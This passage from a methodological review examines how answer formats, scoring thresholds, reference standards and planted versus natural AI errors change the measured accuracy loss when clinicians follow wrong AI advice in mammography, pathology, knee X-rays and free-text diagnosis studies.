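| 3 | 2 | 2 → 5 | 6 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 5 | 7 → 4 | 1 → 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 5 |

*Exact match* counts an answer as correct only if it is the true category. Readers get 28 of 40 right before the advice and 16 after it, so accuracy falls 30 percentage points, from 70% to 40%.

*Match within one grade* also accepts the neighbouring categories. All 40 answers pass before the advice. Afterwards, only the three mammogram answers that moved from category 5 to category 3 fail, so accuracy falls by 7.5 points.

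*Threshold accuracy* is the share of cases in which the reader made the right decision about a biopsy. In this example, the right decision is to choose category 4 or 5 when the true category is 4 or 5, and a lower category otherwise. Threshold accuracy falls 15 points, from 90% to 75%.

*Quadratically weighted kappa* measures agreement beyond chance and penalises each error by the square of its distance, so an error of two categories costs four times as much as an error of one. The formula is

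κ = 1 − (observed penalty)/(expected penalty)

The expected penalty is the penalty readers would get if we shuffled their answers at random among the mammograms. Before the advice, readers make 12 errors, each off by one category, for a penalty of 12. The expected penalty is 96, so kappa is 1 − 12/96, or 0.875. After the advice, the observed penalty is 33 and the expected penalty is 90, so kappa falls to 0.63, a loss of 0.24. Of the 21 penalty points that the advice added, 12 come from three switches from category 5 to category 3, and nine come from the other nine switches.

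The next table keeps the same 12 harmful switches but changes which wrong category the AI suggests. In one version, the AI is always off by one category and never crosses the biopsy threshold (it swaps 2 with 3 and 4 with 5). In another, it is always off by two categories and always crosses the threshold.

| Measure | Before advice | One step, same side of the line | Mixed errors, as above | Two steps, across the line |
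|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Within one grade | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 70% |
| Biopsy decision | 90% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.375 |

The exact-match loss is 30 points in all three versions. The loss in correct biopsy decisions ranges from zero to 30 points, and the loss in kappa is four times as large in the last version as in the first. If a study reports only exact matches, readers can't tell whether the advice left every patient's care unchanged or sent a quarter or more of patients to the wrong next step.

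Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on the mix of cases. If researchers used only the 20 mammograms in categories 3 and 4, the same unaided answers would give a kappa of 0.56 instead of 0.875, while exact accuracy would fall only from 70% to 65%. When grades are close together, chance produces fewer large errors, so the expected penalty is smaller and one-step errors lower kappa more. Two studies can therefore report different losses in kappa because one included more clear-cut cases.

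### Where researchers draw the line

Studies cut the BI-RADS scale at different points. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* counted category 3 and above as positive and found that AI support raised sensitivity from 0.66 to 0.70. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening* counted only categories 4 and 5 as malignant. A reader who moves a cancer from category 4 to category 3 therefore misses it only under the second rule. In the invented example, the same one-step errors lower accuracy by 15 points when the cutoff is at category 3 but have no effect when it is at category 4.

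Many changes of grade do not cross the threshold between a negative and a positive result. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, readers scored prostate scans for suspicion of cancer on PI-RADS, a scale similar to BI-RADS. Their scores with and without AI differed in 1,195 of 3,660 evaluations, but only 608 of those changes turned a negative scan positive or the reverse. Some of the differences must also come from ordinary inconsistency between two readings.

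The measured accuracy loss can also be larger when researchers score the recommended next step instead of the grade. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a supposed AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting estimate and one with a misleading one, and each resident saw only one version. Residents chose a BI-RADS category, which the researchers scored in three groups (1–2, 3 and 4–5), and then recommended a next step.

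| Early-stage residents | Fitting estimate | Misleading estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS group, all cases | 57.3% | 38.7% | 18.6 points |
| Next step, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 points |
| BI-RADS group, malignant cases | 44.0% | 16.0% | 28.0 points |
| Next step, malignant cases | 92.0% | 48.0% | 44.0 points |

Every misleading AI estimate pointed to a different group from the true one, so merging categories hid none of the AI's errors, though it usually hides some. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that automation bias is more evident in recommendations than in BI-RADS categories. This is less clear in the malignant cases, where correct BI-RADS answers fell by 64 percent, from 11 of 25 to 4 of 25, and correct recommendations fell by 48 percent, from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. The residents had fewer correct BI-RADS answers to lose because they often graded malignant cases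 incorrectly even when the AI's estimate fit the case.

Advanced residents lost at most three points on either measure. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, these losses are relative to performance with correct advice. But here each case appeared with both kinds of advice, so differences in case difficulty are much less of a problem.

### One borderline grade in knee X-rays

Grades are hardest to separate when one of them means "doubtful". On the Kellgren-Lawrence scale for knee osteoarthritis, grade 0 is a normal joint, grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 are definite disease of increasing severity. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much the handling of grade 1 changes the apparent effect of AI.

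Their 51 participants were Hungarian high-school students, so the results are weak evidence of how clinicians respond to advice, but the scoring problem is the same. The students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once without AI and once with it, at least 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, they answered first, then saw the AI's yes-or-no verdict, its confidence and a heatmap, and could change their answer.

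The 50 X-rays came from a public collection that labeled 25 as grade 0 and 25 as grade 2 or above. By these labels, the AI was right on 35. It raised students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images and placed 23 at grade 1. Baltay and colleagues scored the students against the panel's grades in three ways. The accuracies with wrong advice given below are calculated from the reported counts of accepted AI errors.

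| Treatment of grade 1 | Left out | Counted as healthy | Counted as diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images scored | 27 | 50 | 50 |
| Images on which the AI was wrong | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Students' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 65% | 54% | 48% |
| Accepted AI errors that were missed disease | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Odds ratio for a right answer, AI against no AI | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

All three columns use the same students, answers and AI outputs. Only the answer key changes, yet the number of wrong-AI cases more than triples and accuracy on them varies by 17 points. None of the three odds ratios differs significantly from 1, the value that means no effect. The odds ratio with the original labels was 1.23.

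The direction of the students' errors also reverses depending on how grade 1 is classified. Most of the AI errors they accepted were false alarms if grade 1 counts as healthy, but all were missed disease if it counts as diseased. When grade 1 is left out, the students couldn't have accepted a false alarm, because the AI made none on the remaining images. Baltay and colleagues therefore don't treat the direction as a finding about behaviour.

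The before-and-after answers give an upper limit on the loss from wrong advice. Scored against the original labels, students changed 59 right answers to wrong ones. Even if all 59 changes happened on the 15 images where the AI was wrong, accuracy on those images fell by at most 7.7 points (59 of 765 answers). Scored against the panel's grades with grade 1 left out, there were 40 such changes and only six images where the AI was wrong, so the upper limit is 13.1 points (40 of 306).

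Neither answer key is clearly better. The panel members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than chance (unweighted kappa 0.18), although they were within one grade of each other 84% of the time. Their grades were also higher on average than the original ones, so the two sets of experts may have used different standards. Much of the change in the AI's apparent benefit came from dropping images. On the 27 images that remained, the original labels also gave a small, non-significant odds ratio (1.14).

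### What Gleason studies can show

The main evidence on AI-assisted Gleason grading comes from Bulten and colleagues. Their 14 pathologists and trainees graded prostate biopsies alone and then, at least three months later, with an AI that coloured the growth patterns on the image and showed a Gleason score and grade group. Grades were scored from 0 (benign) to 5. On 100 biopsies that readers graded both times, their median weighted kappa against an expert reference standard rose from 0.799 to 0.872. On a second set of 87 biopsies from elsewhere, it rose from 0.733 to 0.786. According to the study's 2020 preprint, the AI outperformed 10 of the 14 readers when they worked alone, but only 5 when they had its help.

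Bulten and colleagues selected biopsies without regard to the AI's accuracy, so the set included some that the AI graded wrongly. The overall kappas combine these with the biopsies it graded correctly, so they don't provide an accuracy loss to compare with the mammography figures. Overall kappa could rise even if readers did much worse on the biopsies the AI got wrong, provided there were few of them. Calculating that loss would require each biopsy's true grade, the AI's grade, and each reader's grade with and without the AI. A separate kappa for the wrong-AI biopsies wouldn't be enough, because it would also depend on how widely their grades were spread.

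Readers always worked alone first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Bulten and colleagues added 60 biopsies that readers had not seen to check whether reading the same ones twice had an effect, but readers could still have become better at grading in general or more used to the digital viewer.

It is also hard to say when an AI's Gleason grade is wrong. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*, individual pathologists' weighted kappas for grading agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 on one set of biopsies, and the AI's was 0.77. The AI's kappa was 0.90 on the biopsies where the pathologists reached a consensus, so many of its apparent errors were on biopsies where the pathologists disagreed. Bulten and colleagues settled some disagreements of a single grade group by majority vote, so an AI that is one group off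 may agree with one of the three experts who set the reference standard.

Newer studies don't necessarily fill the gap. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared an AI system for assigning Gleason grade groups with 11 unaided pathologists, but didn't have any pathologists use the system. The paper describes automation bias in pathology as an "incompletely characterised risk".

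Gleason grading needs data that separate the errors pathologists also made without AI from those they made only with it, as in this example from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI assistance, including 120 on which the AI was wrong. The final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of the 120 (77.5%), but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the high match rate alone doesn't show strong deference. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, so following the AI lowered accuracy on the 120 cases by at most 10 percentage points.

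## Free-text diagnosis and multiple-choice questions

Readers who assign BI-RADS categories or Gleason grades choose from a short, fixed list. When clinicians write a diagnosis in their own words, researchers can't list the possible answers in advance and must decide which wordings count as correct. Those decisions affect how often a guess is scored as correct and how far wrong advice can lower accuracy.

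### Why free text has no fixed chance level

In the guessing model, free text had unlimited answers, so a guess was never right. This is nearly true of a blind guess, because there are so many possible diagnoses. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with large language models and matched every written diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that contains more than 83,000 disorders.

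A physician who guesses at a free-text diagnosis chooses among the few diseases that fit the patient. If five equally likely diseases remain, a single guess is right 20% of the time, and a list of three includes the right disease 60% of the time. The chance level therefore depends on how far the case description narrows the possibilities and how many diagnoses each physician may submit.

Whether a free-text diagnosis counts as correct also depends on the graders. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, three family physicians accepted exact matches and synonyms. They accepted a broader category only when a primary care doctor couldn't have identified the subtype with the information available. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda,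 Wies and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to grade free-text answers from other LLMs, which had to be as detailed as the reference diagnosis. If the reference diagnosis is viral myocarditis, the family physicians might well accept "myocarditis" (inflammation of the heart muscle), but the LLM grader should not. In Zöller and colleagues' data, 34% of cases had several correct diagnoses, and naming any one of them was enough.

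The three family physicians agreed almost perfectly when grading physicians' diagnoses (Fleiss' kappa was 0.90), but three graders with a stricter rule could agree just as well and report a lower accuracy for the same answers.

Listing the options raises accuracy by more than lucky guesses can explain. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 LLMs on medical questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with them and 50.9% without. If the LLMs answered 50.9% of the questions correctly and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, they would score about 63%. The other 19 points may arise because an LLM can pick out an answer it couldn't produce, or rule out some of the options. Some exam questions also make little sense without their options, and strict grading of free-text answers would widen the gap further.

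Students show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thin. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled results from three studies. Students scored 0.52 standard deviations lower when they wrote an answer of one to four words than when they chose from a list, but the difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 0.86 and became significant when the reviewers dropped one study with the opposite result. The investigators in that study had marked the short answers by hand, so generous marking may have contributed to its result.

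Clinicians usually answer fewer questions correctly in free text than in multiple choice, so they have fewer correct answers that wrong AI advice could change. This was the case for the physicians who typed skin diagnoses in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

### One list of diagnoses, several scores

Suppose a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and the AI wrongly suggests a panic attack. The physician has already listed three diagnoses, the most allowed. *Top-1* scoring gives one mark if the first diagnosis is right, and *top-3* scoring gives one if any of the three is. The *reciprocal rank*, which Zöller and colleagues also used, gives a full mark if the correct diagnosis is listed first, half a mark if it is second and a third if it is third.

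| List before the advice | List after the advice | Top-1 | Top-3 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, pneumonia, pericarditis | **Panic attack**, embolism, pneumonia | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1/2 |
| Embolism, pneumonia, pericarditis | Embolism, pneumonia, **panic attack** | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Pneumonia, pericarditis, embolism | **Panic attack**, pneumonia, pericarditis | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1/3 → 0 |

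In the first row, the wrong suggestion lowers the top-1 score by a full mark and leaves the top-3 score unchanged. In the last row, the physician had the same three diagnoses in a different order, and the suggestion lowers only the top-3 score, again by a full mark.

Scoring with a rubric can be more lenient than either, because it also gives marks for reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah (2025), physicians named three leading diagnoses and the findings for and against each one, and earned a point for every plausible diagnosis and correct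 finding. A panic attack can plausibly cause chest pain and breathlessness, so a physician who followed the wrong suggestion in the example might lose no points.

In the trial, physicians who received flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower on the rubric (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points lower on their top diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6). The smaller loss on the rubric was expected, but the intervals overlap a good deal. If both averages cover all six cases and the flawed advice did no harm on the three without inserted errors, the losses on the other three were about twice as large.

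The scoring rule also determines which cases count as wrong-AI cases. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a multiple-choice quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine, but asked for free-text answers. One group saw a list of five possible diagnoses from the LLM GPT-4. The first diagnosis was right in 65% of the cases, and the list contained the right diagnosis in 80%, so the AI was wrong on seven cases by top-1 scoring and on four by top-5 scoring. In the other three cases, the right diagnosis was lower on the list.

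### Matching a suggestion that nobody saw

By the earlier formula, free text should produce almost no coincident errors. Cusacovich and colleagues measured how often they occur. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, 260 in total, and submitted up to three diagnoses after each. The researchers chose difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated suggestions, but physicians saw them in only 140 consultations, chosen at random, and not in the other 120. The graders didn't know in which consultations the physicians had seen the suggestions.

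The AI's suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. The first two rows below are the study's counts, and the last two are estimates from its other published totals.

| Consultations with a wrong suggestion | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of consultations | 51 | 47 |
| First diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |
| First diagnosis was right | 6 (12%) | 14 (30%) |
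| First diagnosis was a different wrong one | 16 (31%) | 14 (30%) |

The 40.4% directly measures coincident errors, because these physicians never saw the suggestion and so couldn't have deferred to it. If the physicians who saw suggestions would also have matched them 40.4% of the time without seeing them, about 21 of their 29 matches would have happened anyway, and the AI caused only about eight.

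Even those eight are uncertain, because the difference in matching rates was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between physicians and cases (P = 0.09). The adjusted rate was 17.0 points higher with visible suggestions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points lower to 36.8 points higher, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

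The estimates in the table suggest a top-1 accuracy loss of about 18 points, from 30% to 12%. We calculated them by taking the number of right first diagnoses in each group (79 and 61) and subtracting those that matched a right suggestion (73 and 47). This assumes that the graders counted the physician's and the AI's diagnoses as matching whenever both were right. The estimated loss is also imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 34 points even if we ignore that each physician contributed several consultations. The share of other wrong diagnoses was almost the same in both groups, so the additional matches seem to have replaced right answers.

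When the AI's suggestions were hidden, physicians gave a wrong first diagnosis in 33 of the 47 consultations, and 19 of those 33 diagnoses matched the AI's error. The formula would predict a match rate this high only for a task with fewer than three possible answers. Physicians could write any diagnosis, but their mistakes clustered on a few tempting ones.

### Why physicians and AI make the same mistakes

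Some cases are hard for both physicians and AI. By the same estimates, physicians who couldn't see the AI's suggestion were right in 64% of consultations where it was right and in only 30% where it was wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) compares this problem to a classic software experiment, in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same difficult inputs far more often than chance would predict. LLMs also learn from medical texts written by people, so they may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians.

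Amoei and colleagues recommend testing for shared weaknesses by comparing the share of cases that a clinician and an LLM both get wrong with the product of their separate error rates. If the clinician errs on 9.5% of cases and the LLM on 7.5%, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. A shared error rate of 1.5% would be about twice that.

Data from Zöller and colleagues allow this test to be applied to free-text diagnoses. Physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the best LLM did so in 34%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases, but both missed it in about 24%. This doesn't mean they gave the same wrong diagnosis. When a physician and an LLM were both wrong, they were less likely to put the same diagnosis first than they were across all cases.

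Two features of the Spanish simulation probably raised its rate of coincident errors. First, the AI received information only from the physician's conversation with the patient. If the physician never asked about a recent long flight, the AI couldn't take it into account either, and both might overlook a blood clot. In Zöller and colleagues' study, by contrast, physicians and LLMs had the same case information. Second, the Spanish researchers compared each first diagnosis with the suggestions that the AI had labelled highly likely, so there may have been more than one wrong suggestion to match.

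The AI's dependence on the conversation also weakens the comparison between visible and hidden suggestions. A physician who sees a suggestion may ask different questions, which changes the AI's input and can change whether it ends up wrong. The random assignment covered all 260 consultations, so the two groups may not be comparable within the 98 that had wrong suggestions. It is somewhat reassuring that the AI was wrong about equally often in both groups (36% and 39%).

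An AI can also copy the clinician. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an LLM gave its diagnoses either before or after the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, the LLM listed all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. If an LLM has already seen the physician's answer, an error they share may have started with the physician.

Comparisons between types of advice are also complicated by errors that radiologists and the AI make independently. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis matched it in 25% to 31% of cases when it was wrong, depending on whether the explanation was right. Radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses matched a wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80%. Lists may well make wrong advice more persuasive, but these rates include errors that radiologists would have made alone.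 The rates also cover different cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on five of the 20 cases when it gave a single diagnosis and on seven when it gave a ranked list. If the additional cases also mislead radiologists working alone, the matching rate would rise even if radiologists deferred to the AI no more often.

### A closed list with one common answer

Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, also compared how often doctors gave the same wrong answer as the AI with and without its help. Eleven doctors in Thailand read 150 ultrasound images of the bile ducts and surrounding organs twice, once with the AI and once without, four weeks apart. They chose from 15 answers: normal or one of 14 abnormalities.

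When the AI's top suggestion was wrong, the odds that a doctor gave the same answer were 3.9 times as high with the AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 6.2). When all three of its top suggestions were wrong, the odds were 3.8 times as high. The corresponding odds ratio in the Spanish simulation was 2.1 (0.9 to 5.2). The intervals overlap, so the two studies don't show that either group was easier to mislead. As in the wound-care study, the odds ratios alone don't give the loss in accuracy.

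The chance level of 6.7% is also misleading here because it assumes that all 15 answers are equally likely. In fact, 107 of the 150 images were normal, so a doctor who always answered "normal" would score 71%. The doctors' average accuracy was 68% in the first session and 72% in the second, and some doctors used the AI in each session. Several told interviewers that they had noticed how many images were normal. When one answer is this common, a doctor and an AI will often make the same error by coincidence, because both will call an image normal if they miss the abnormality.

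### Multiple-choice questions with cited sources

In a before-and-after study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions. After each first answer, they saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer.

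Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 harmful switches. We can also use the published totals to separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| First answer right | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) |
| Final answer right | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) |

When CORA's advice was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell by 18.5 points, from 52.2% to 33.7%. Comparing the accuracy of final answers after correct and wrong advice would instead give a 56-point gap. Of the 23 harmful switches, 17 happened when CORA was wrong. In the other six, physicians changed a correct answer even though CORA agreed with it.

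Relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of initially right answers that physicians kept after wrong advice, was 64.6% (31 of 48). The other 35% equals the relative loss in accuracy, because no physician who started with a wrong answer reached the right one when CORA was also wrong.

RSR depended strongly on how physicians judged the citations.

| Answers physicians gave up when they disagreed with CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
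|---|---|---|
| Right answer, CORA wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Wrong answer, CORA right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, RSR was 34.8% (8 of 23), compared with 92.0% (23 of 25) when none did. Physicians were also much more likely to accept correct advice when a citation seemed to support it. Without such a citation, they were better at telling good advice from bad, but they rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that could have helped them.

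This doesn't prove that citations caused the harmful switches. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to find support for it. The researchers didn't vary citation quality or include a group without citations. The results also come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

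Chanda and colleagues also tested LLMs without physicians, on 2,207 multiple-choice questions and 437 free-text questions. They did not pool the two sets because accuracies are not directly comparable across answer formats. The results for the strongest and weakest of the five LLMs show how much information pooling would have hidden.

| LLM | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 92.7% | 77.1% |
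| GPT-5 with CORA | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 alone | 76.9% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 with CORA | 85.5% | 60.2% |

CORA raised Gemma 3's accuracy by 8.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 22.7 points on free-text questions. Guessing explains little of this difference, because correcting for guesses among four options would increase the multiple-choice gain only to about 11.5 points. A pooled gain would depend mainly on how many questions of each type were included.

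The content of the questions may explain more. The multiple-choice questions came mostly from public exam collections that may have been in the LLMs' training data, while the free-text questions came from case reports published after training ended. CORA also searched guidelines and a textbook for the multiple-choice questions but older case reports for the free-text ones. Comparing the two sets therefore can't isolate the effect of the answer format. Physicians answered only multiple-choice questions, so the study has no free-text loss to compare with the 18.5-point loss.

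## Planted errors, written vignettes and real images

A physician answering an exam question reads the relevant findings in a paragraph, while a radiologist reading a mammogram has to find them first. The wrong advice in a study can be a *planted error*, which the researchers made up, or a *natural error*, which a working AI system produced. Researchers can combine either kind of error with any kind of case material, and both choices affect the accuracy loss.

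Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. Of the 45, 29 used images or video, 12 used written vignettes (short case descriptions) and 4 used heart tracings. Twelve had a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. The review required at least 30 participants, which removed 222 papers at the final screening stage. This rule would also exclude the 2023 mammography experiment, with 27 radiologists, and the lung pathology trial, with eight pathologists. Smaller studies may therefore have a different mix of designs.

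### What the clinician sees

Whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the diagnostic work by choosing the findings and putting them into words. A careful reader will probably notice a finding that contradicts the AI's wrong answer, but may have no way to catch the error if the text leaves that finding out.

The 16 vignettes in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* contained only the patient's history and vital signs. The correct diagnoses included a collapsed lung and an inflamed heart muscle, which doctors would normally confirm with imaging or other tests. Without test results, physicians make more mistakes on their own, which reduces the accuracy loss because there are fewer right answers for wrong advice to overturn. But they also have less evidence for rejecting wrong advice, which increases the loss.

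Real patient records avoid some of this selection. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four children each, two with an AI tool and two without. The tool underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested whether the child had autism. Participants could refer the child for an autism evaluation, decline to refer but continue to monitor, decline to refer, or choose "other".

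Participants using the tool were right in 62.5% of decisions (20 of 32) when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% (4 of 10) when it was wrong. Leroy and colleagues describe this gap as characteristic of automation bias, but it was not statistically significant, and the wrong suggestions concerned only two children. Participants working without the tool were right 66.7% of the time, slightly more often than those who received correct suggestions.

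For one of the two children, called River, three of six participants were right without the tool and two of six with it. The tool wrongly suggested that River did not have autism. River's record still contained a sentence saying that the child had autism, which the researchers had meant to remove, and this should have made the tool's advice easier to reject.

Training seemed to matter a great deal. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had completed their medical training were right in four of six decisions, and the others were wrong in all four of theirs. The researchers found a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the suggestion, but ten decisions about two children are very weak evidence about expertise.

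The answer options make these accuracies harder to interpret. A doctor may sensibly refer a child who turns out not to have autism, because a referral is not a diagnosis. Participants could also move a slider that made the tool stricter or more lenient, which could change its suggestion, so some may have seen a correct suggestion in a case where the researchers counted it as wrong.

Clinicians reading images have to find the evidence as well as interpret it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Physicians did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice on two X-rays that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Describing those findings in a written vignette would remove much of the risk of missing them.

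In a consultation, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the clinician also has to ask the patient for the evidence. A clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion early may never hear about a symptom that contradicts it.

Real patients provide the most realistic test, but researchers often don't know which AI outputs were wrong. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians saw the AI's list of diagnoses before choosing their own. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top-ranked one in 60.9%. Researchers did not independently establish the correct diagnosis for every visit, so these figures measure agreement with the AI and can't be used to calculate how much accuracy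 clinicians lost when it was wrong.

Laboratory studies can reproduce some features of real practice, such as time pressure. Aubreville put pathology experts under time pressure while they estimated the share of tumour cells. Wrong advice did not overturn their correct judgments more often than it did without time pressure, but its effects seemed more severe.

### Where the wrong answer comes from

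Researchers can plant errors on any case, including cases that nearly every clinician gets right. A working AI fails more often on unusual or ambiguous cases, which also tend to be hard for people. Suppose that wrong advice makes readers give up 30% of the answers they would get right unaided, on easy and hard cases alike. Their accuracy then falls by 27 points on easy cases, from 90% to 63%, but by only 9 points on hard cases, from 30% to 21%.

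There are exceptions. In the Swedish eardrum study, the three images with planted errors were much harder than the other 18. The radiographers who judged X-rays of the arm and hand were more accurate unaided on the examinations their AI got wrong than on those it got right. Researchers therefore have to measure how hard the wrong-AI cases are rather than infer it from whether the errors were planted.

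Planting errors lets researchers remove differences in difficulty. Gaube and colleagues attached wrong advice to two of the eight X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, so every X-ray appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. A working AI usually gives one output per case, so researchers who study natural errors need unaided readings of the same cases or a group that can't see the AI's suggestions.

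The chest X-ray experiment had no unaided readings, but its results show how often physicians rejected wrong advice.

| Response to the two wrong suggestions | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28% | 17% |
| Rejected one | 44% | 41% |
| Rejected neither | 28% | 42% |
| Average rejection rate | 50% | 38% |

Gaube and colleagues write that radiologists performed 40.10% better with accurate advice and the other physicians 37.53% better. These are almost certainly percentage points. A gain of 40 points takes radiologists from 50% to about 90%, which fits the odds ratio of about 11 in their regression, while a relative gain of 40% would take them only to 71%. The gap includes any help that correct advice gave, but it doesn't come from differences in how hard the X-rays were.

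Physicians could accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and write their own. If the suggestion was wrong, any rejection counted as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. This rule turns a free-text task into a yes-or-no task, and it makes accuracy with wrong advice look higher than strict marking would.

Researchers who plant errors also decide how convincing they are. Gaube and colleagues backed each wrong diagnosis with plausible findings and consulted six radiologists to make sure the advice was believable. Human experts wrote all the advice, and physicians were about equally accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. Tschandl and colleagues moved the high probabilities from the correct skin diagnoses to randomly chosen ones. Natural errors are often convincing already,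 because whatever in the image misled the AI may also mislead a person.

Researchers can also build errors into the AI itself. In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was to be the cause. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that 457 clinicians took part and that the researchers trained some models to be biased. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

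| AI output shown | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with a heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with a heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps showed which parts of the X-ray influenced the model. For the biased models, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but this did not significantly reduce the harm.

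These errors share features with both planted and natural ones, because a working model produced them by following a rule the researchers had chosen. The pneumonia model responded to the patient's age, not to how hard the X-ray was to read, so its errors could easily occur in ordinary cases, where clinicians' accuracy was high enough to drop a long way.

The 11.3-point loss measures the effect of wrong advice only imperfectly, though. The baseline came from two separate vignettes, so differences in difficulty could affect the comparison. A model that predicts pneumonia in every patient over 80 will also be right about those who have it. Unless the researchers excluded these patients, the loss averages over correct and incorrect predictions, and the loss from incorrect predictions alone would be larger. The result also depends on the answer format, because someone must choose a cut-off before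 a judgment of likelihood can be scored as right or wrong.

### Natural errors on real lung slides

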